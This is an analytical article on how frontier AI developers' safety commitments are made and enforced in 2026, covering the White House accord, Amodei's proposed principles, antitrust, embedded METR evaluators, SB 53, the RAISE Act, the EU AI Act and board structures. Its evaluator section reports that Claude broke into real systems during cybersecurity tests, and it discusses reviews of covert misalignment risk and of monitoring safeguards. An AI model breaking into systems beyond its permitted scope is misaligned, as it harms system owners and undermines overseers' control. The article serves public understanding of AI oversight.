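Amodei's rivals responded within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Neither made a specific commitment for his company. Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators.

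That night David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, Berkowitz reports. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to control the rules meant to restrain it.

A developer's refusal to slow down alone wouldn't prove bad faith, because even a sincere developer may refuse in a prisoner's dilemma. But the companies didn't need anyone's consent to admit evaluators, publish measurements of their progress, or state exactly what they would do if others joined them. Altman accepted much of this a few days later. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, and that pacing meant accepting slower progress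 than might otherwise be possible.

### The White House accord

On September 29, six company leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new term for AI. The company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

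Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, assign an internal team to check that this monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it too, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the whole system. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the accord's text, which sets no capability threshold and no penalty. The accord also establishes no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both report compliance after doing very different things. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves, Infosecurity Magazine reports. In practice, then, the main penalty for a breach would be damage to the company's reputation.

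The accord isn't really a reciprocal commitment either. Each company promises to apply the controls whether or not the law requires them. But unlike the developers in the repeated game, the signatories haven't settled what counts as a breach or what the others will do if one company stops.

The accord may still be a useful start. Meta and xAI, neither of which had promised embedded evaluators in September, agreed to some form of outside assessment, and the regular meetings could produce more precise standards. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions unanswered. Amodei also welcomed the accord but argued that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public,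 according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### Amodei's second essay

That argument led Amodei to ask for a law. In his second essay, published on November 30, he proposed five principles for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out these principles.

| Principle | What the law would do |
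|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require assessments when a company begins to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as for general release, and make companies disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Require tests by a government agency or an approved third party, and let the authorities block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Give independent evaluators access close to an employee's |
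| Speed limit | Impose a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve its successors |
| Pacing | Let the authorities block a model that reaches a capability threshold without matching safety and security |

The last principle is an if-then commitment with an outside judge. It is consistent with Anthropic's argument that it could not stop alone, though it looks like a reversal because the company had given up its own promise to pause nine months earlier. A developer that would accept a threshold only if its rivals had to should want such a law, but so might one that wanted credit for supporting a law it didn't expect Congress to pass. The essay's voluntary measures are therefore better evidence of Anthropic's intentions.

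Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would wait longer if its safeguards weren't good enough by January. Smaller research projects continued. The company moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

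The delay is more relevant to safety thresholds than Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because it risked some of the company's lead. Amodei called it substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR had estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of a year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks did before. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The essay contained other news, but investors don't seem to have expected the delay to do lasting damage.

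Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Models it has found safe for internal use can still do safety and security research during that time. The wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require. He described it as a first step that Anthropic might extend. The difference probably also shows roughly how much less the company is willing to do when its rivals don't have to do the same.

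Anthropic's pause in the general release of new frontier models needs a similar qualification. Eadicicco notes that the company had kept releasing models that autumn, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

OpenAI has also done more than endorse the idea. Besides pausing in September after an accident, it has published its progress in perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. On November 22, Pachocki called on developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring they would need before crossing each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI adopted the proposal eight days later and suggested that the first threshold depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor their models.

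With a shared measure, each company could see when another had reached a threshold. But a perplexity score depends on the text the model has to predict, so someone independent would need to run the same test on every company's models. Agreeing on how much monitoring is enough would be harder.

Less is on record about Google DeepMind and xAI. Google and xAI signed the accord. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI appears to have announced a delay like Anthropic's.

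### Competition law

An agreement between rivals to slow down could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids unreasonable restraints of trade, and Holland & Knight explain that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output. If the court decided that the agreement's only purpose was to limit competition, it would strike the agreement down without considering the benefits. Otherwise, it would weigh the benefits against the harm. An agreement to fund safety research together, while each company sets its own timetable, would be much safer legally. Because of the legal risk of a joint slowdown, Amodei suggested in his first essay that the government might have to mediate or waive some of the rules.

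Officials have mostly replied that legitimate safety work needs no antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. Nobody had asked for one by September 17, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Three weeks later, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

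The disagreement over whether antitrust law prevents AI companies from cooperating on safety is partly about different kinds of cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that companies can already share information about vulnerabilities and incidents, and that each can slow its own work. Joint decisions about release dates, investment in training or the pace of progress carry more legal risk. New government guidance might reduce that risk, but private parties could still sue.

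Competition law is a real obstacle to the most important part of a reciprocal commitment, the agreement to stop together. It doesn't explain a company's failure to admit evaluators or publish clear thresholds. A law that imposed the same threshold on every company would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

### Developers outside the agreement

A law would also bind American companies that refuse to join. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei arguing that regulation is the most effective way to control the pace because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Such a law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and Trump has cited the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules.

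Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all the American companies stopped and Chinese developers carried on, the lead would be gone in that time. If the American companies slowed to half speed, it would last 12 to 24 months. A six-week stop by all of them would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead. The lead is enough for a short pause or a moderate slowdown, but not a long halt. These figures assume that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. To the extent that Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), they would slow down too.

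Amodei wants to lengthen the United States' lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, ending China's remote access to data centers, and acting against distillation. Mowshowitz supports this approach and agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

But measures meant to keep China behind may make it less willing to join the third step. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Alberto's newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The two countries would also find it hard to check each other's compliance. If China could hide a breach for 12 rounds, the promise would hold only with a discount factor of at least 0.94. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which is useful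 but falls far short of verification.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what restraint can achieve. Their developers can't recall them, and users can remove their safeguards. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a developer that acts alone in holding back a dangerous model may delay the spread of its abilities by only about four months. That delay can still help if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit. A reciprocal threshold would also have to cover the release of weights, which the accord's four layers of control don't limit.

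### Whether joint restraint protects incumbents

Critics also suspect that leading developers want rules because the rules would hurt smaller competitors more. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls Amodei's plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, since Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks governments to impose it on everyone else. A $20 million annual audit would take 0.04% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but 20% at one with $100 million. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies have raised similar concerns about a waiver.

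The second essay partly answers this. The principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which exempts most startups, though not one about to catch up. Townhall had complained that the first essay didn't mention product liability, which could cost Anthropic more than audits. In November, Amodei wrote that companies that comply with the new rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite.

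Competition officials will always have some reason to suspect these promises, because a cartel is also a reciprocal commitment. In the repeated game, each developer earns 3 when both hold back and 1 when they compete. Companies that agree to restrict output to raise their profits face the same kind of payoffs. The promise is credible because both companies gain from it, and that shared gain also worries competition officials.

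The public should judge an agreement between AI companies by what it restricts. A cap on the rate of progress protects the leading companies' position however safe their models are. A threshold that stops a developer only until it has adequate safeguards is easier to defend, because any company, including a new one, can get past it by making its model safer.

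## Law, outside evaluators and company structure as enforcement

In the earlier example, a developer with a close rival was $3 billion better off breaking its promise to stop than keeping it. Outsiders can remove that advantage by making a breach easier to detect, punishing it more heavily, doing more damage to the developer's reputation, or reducing what the developer gains by continuing. None of this helps much if the developer can waive the enforcement first, so it also matters who has the power to waive each measure.

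### Evaluators and the chance of getting caught

Better detection can do more than a large fine. In the example, raising the developer's chance of getting caught from 50% to 90% would close the gap. If the chance stayed at 50%, closing the gap would take an extra fine of $6 billion.

In October 2026, six METR employees became Anthropic's first embedded evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with alignment colleagues.

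The evaluators' only real power is to publish their findings. Anthropic can't veto findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This was a concession, since Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom.

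| Level of access | What evaluators see | Whether they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Yes, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge |
| Third (METR) | About as much as an employee | Yes, on similar terms to the second level |

Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no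 other case as severe. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had hidden the January incident, but the company hadn't known about it for seven months, and nobody can hold a company to a promise about events that it has missed.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR isn't independent, doesn't have enough staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks such ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR also helped Anthropic with its first safety framework, so it has some stake in the approach's success.

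Some measures help protect evaluators' independence. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR keeps the embedded team separate from its other work with the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators.

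Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A supervisor has a legal right to be in the building and can order the bank to change what it does, while METR can only write about what it sees. Still, Anthropic couldn't throw the evaluators out quietly. Most outsiders would take it as a warning if it did so shortly before a major release, so the power to revoke access is less useful for hiding a breach than it looks. Gradual obstruction, such as slower answers and longer redactions, would be harder to spot. METR proposed some defenses the day before Anthropic's announcement, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

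OpenAI promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, but it doesn't appear to have given any evaluator a permanent place, though it has let METR in for particular projects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each provided access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how it monitored them. Such engagements are useful, but a company that agrees to them one at a time can decline the next when it has something to hide.

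### What METR could and couldn't establish

METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In May 2026, it found that an Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would automate AI research (METR, 2026). METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

In October, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) that deals with misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's report argues that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if both claims were wrong.

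*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

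The argument relies partly on the model's limited ability, which a developer in a race is working to overcome. If the other parts of the argument don't improve, it will no longer support the same conclusion for some future model.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, under an agreement that predated the embedded team, so they couldn't check the company's claims against its systems. The unpublished examples in that version still led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

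Two assessments that METR published on November 5 drew on much more information. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data on the pace of Anthropic's research and interviewed employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A year earlier, few developers would have let an outside evaluator publicly express doubts about a threshold, but METR's opinion didn't oblige Anthropic to do anything.

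Readers also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

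McCandlish's reason for the redactions is a good one if acceleration is the danger, but a company that wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason and make the same redactions. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR gains nothing when Anthropic releases a model early. However, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own staff disagreed about some of it.

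### Fines for breaking one's own framework

California was the first US state to make developers legally answerable for their safety frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law also forbids large developers from misstating their compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. PolicyRisk notes that only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines.

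If the developer has a 50% chance of getting caught, a $1 million fine adds $500,000 to the expected cost of a breach, about one six-thousandth of the $3 billion shortfall. At those odds, the developer would have to commit 6,000 separate violations for the expected fines to close the gap. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum fine at $10 million, which would have reduced that number to 600.

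SB 53 probably does more to help the state find out what developers are doing. Large developers must report critical safety incidents and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The California Legislature's text of the bill exempts this information from public records requests. Officials may therefore learn about a breach that the public never hears of, and then the developer's reputation won't suffer unless the attorney general acts. Legislators also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in actual harm, so developers may not have to report some near misses.

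New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. According to Davis Polk, large developers will have to publish frameworks and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York's law could become stricter than California's over time, because officials could specify what a framework must contain without waiting for the legislature.

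Two publications by the law firm Morrison Foerster give different maximum fines under the RAISE Act. *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* puts them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation. Neither amount is large enough to influence a decision worth billions of dollars.

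The European Union's AI Act is much stronger on paper. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", whether or not they have promised to. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, which could cost a developer more than the fine.

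| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations (accounts differ) | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |
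| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, define in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and proceed with a model only if its risks are within those levels. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds it. Like the Seoul commitments, the code lets each developer set its own risk thresholds, but a regulator can now ask to see the reasoning.

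For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. If the chance of detection stayed at 50%, the fine would add $0.75 billion to the expected cost of a breach, a quarter of the shortfall. The fine would help more in combination with embedded evaluators, because the developer would keep its promise once the chance of detection reached 74%, rather than almost 88%.

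Neither the Commission nor California's attorney general appears to have fined a frontier developer under these laws by early December 2026. The Commission had held its power to fine for only four months. In California, the attorney general would have to prove that a company violated a document it wrote itself. OpenAI's dispute with its critics over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests this could be hard to prove, because OpenAI said the relevant wording was ambiguous.

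The federal government could also weaken the American laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's law already lets developers report incidents under a federal standard instead of the state's, if the state's regulator finds the federal standard at least substantially equivalent.

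Developers can try to influence what replaces these laws. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a leaked bill, drafted by Anthropic and shared with Congress, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthropic had supported SB 53, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He concedes that the company could have handled the draft bill better.

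### Whether penalties make developers promise less

A law that punishes broken promises gives developers a reason to promise less. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover certain subjects but doesn't say how strict it must be, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by committing to little. It can also amend the framework, provided it publishes any material change and a short explanation within 30 days. The same freedom to amend weakened Anthropic's promise to pause, and SB 53's fine doesn't restrict it.

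Anthropic now separates its legal duties from its voluntary promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says in a footnote that "separate compliance frameworks" address laws such as SB 53 when those laws define catastrophic risk differently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, and that the framework contained nothing binding about models used inside the company. Amodei defended both the compliance framework and the February changes to the main policy as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI also has a separate compliance document.

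If only the compliance document is binding under SB 53, a developer could violate its better-known policy without breaking the law. It might still be liable if it lied about violating the policy.

The size of the fine can't explain much of this caution. A company that thought a strict promise was worth even $10 million in goodwill wouldn't give it up to avoid an expected fine of half a million. Companies may care more about the embarrassment of an official finding against them, or about giving other plaintiffs evidence. Higher fines would give companies more reason to promise less, unless legislators also set a minimum for what they must promise.

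Keeping the ambitious policy separate from the legally enforceable document may also be better than combining them. If every sentence of Anthropic's main policy carried legal risk, its lawyers would probably have removed the more ambitious parts, and outsiders would have lost a standard to judge the company by. The separation is harmful mainly when readers assume the ambitious document is enforceable.

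A legal duty that doesn't depend on a company's own promise avoids most of the problem. A company can't escape the EU's requirement to reduce systemic risk by writing a weaker framework, although it can argue about what the requirement means. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes common minimum thresholds partly for this reason. Auditors could measure companies against them now, and a regulator with the power to impose consequences could enforce them later.

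### When a public statement creates liability

American law already forbids companies to deceive their customers, and a safety framework is a public statement about how a company will behave. In mid-October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry begun that summer. The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

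Privacy policies, which companies also wrote for themselves, show how far this enforcement can go. The commission began to treat breaking the promises in them as deception. In 2012, Facebook settled one such case by accepting an order on how it handled users' data, and in 2019 the commission fined it $5 billion for violating that order. At a 50% chance of detection, a fine that large would add an expected penalty of $2.5 billion, which covers most of the $3 billion missing in the example. A company also can't amend a federal order on its own, the way it can amend its own framework.

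Such a case would be harder to bring over a capability threshold. The commission has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affected their choices. Most customers choose a model for what it can do, and a developer that calls its framework a living document has warned them that it may change. The commission can also drop the inquiry at any time, and Trump, who appointed its chair, has told AI companies to police themselves.

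On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and that the plaintiffs cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

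Kasky v. Nike is a precedent for using those laws against a company's statements about its own conduct. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Nike's public defense of conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, which left Nike open to a lawsuit if the statements were false. Nike settled the following year. Anyone could bring such a case then, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property themselves, which could be difficult for groups worried about a future catastrophe.

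The nonprofits' suit is a poor test of safety thresholds, because it could succeed without any developer having broken a promise. It would also penalize honesty about risk if a court treated executives' warnings as evidence against them. Executives would then have an obvious reason to stop giving warnings, and a developer's lawyers would have good reason to worry about any report that admits a significant risk. A case about a specific broken commitment would give companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also another reason to write them vaguely.

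Anthropic's stock market listing has added public investors to the groups that can sue it. They can seek damages if they lose money because the company misled them about something important, which could include its safety record. But American courts often dismiss claims over vague or aspirational statements, so here too a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one.

### Staff as enforcers

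Employees may be better placed than anyone to notice a broken promise. They can also punish a breach by leaving or by complaining publicly, which can damage the developer's reputation. SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger or a violation. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that whistleblowers can sue on their own behalf and recover their legal fees. Legislators removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill.

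On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

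The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has real secrets to protect, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule for a good reason. But the dismissals could weaken enforcement even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who aren't sure what they may share will now be more careful about what they say. SB 53 offers limited help because it covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators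 such as METR. A developer could fix this by stating in writing what its staff may tell evaluators, and by letting evaluators interview them in private, as METR has proposed.

In the same week, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes Robinson's argument that the companies aren't being nearly careful enough and that the remedy has to go deeper than specific rules or new laws. Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, and said he had never knowingly met an OpenAI colleague with experience in such fields. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the critique substantial and correct.

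The person who led the writing of OpenAI's thresholds put little faith in rules alone. His resignation drew attention to the problem, but the company also lost someone who knew exactly what the framework was supposed to require. Staff can usually resign in protest only once, and those who remain may be the ones who object least.

### Boards and the gain from carrying on

A developer's gain from breaking its promise affects its decision only if the people in charge care about that gain. Ordinary shareholders would usually object to a company giving up billions of dollars, and could replace the directors responsible. Anthropic's structure largely prevents shareholders from replacing directors in this way. Its filing to go public in October 2026 gives public shareholders almost no control, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon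 Musk* (2026).

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. A single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own, and they lose this control only if the number of founders in that company stays below three for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote.

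Anthropic's structure makes it easier for the company to stop at a safety threshold, because investors can't punish its leaders for a long delay, but it does less to make the company stop. If the founders wanted to carry on past a threshold, the main check would be the directors the trust elects, who would have to be willing to overrule them. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended, so its strength depends partly on whose consent an amendment needs. Mowshowitz thought the required approvals from executives, the board and trustees were among the few parts of Anthropic's policy likely to matter, though the company can amend those too.

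Protection from shareholders also doesn't remove the leaders' own reasons for racing. Calvin criticized Anthropic for commenting, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". In his reply, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's example is far more effective at raising industry standards when the company is at the frontier. Founders who think this way could give up most of their wealth and still see losing the lead as a serious loss for safety.

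When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general declined to object after securing several concessions. One requires the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company to consider only its mission, and ignore shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. OpenAI made this commitment to a public official, so it is harder to drop than a commitment in the company's own safety framework. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely argue that this requires OpenAI to build it first.
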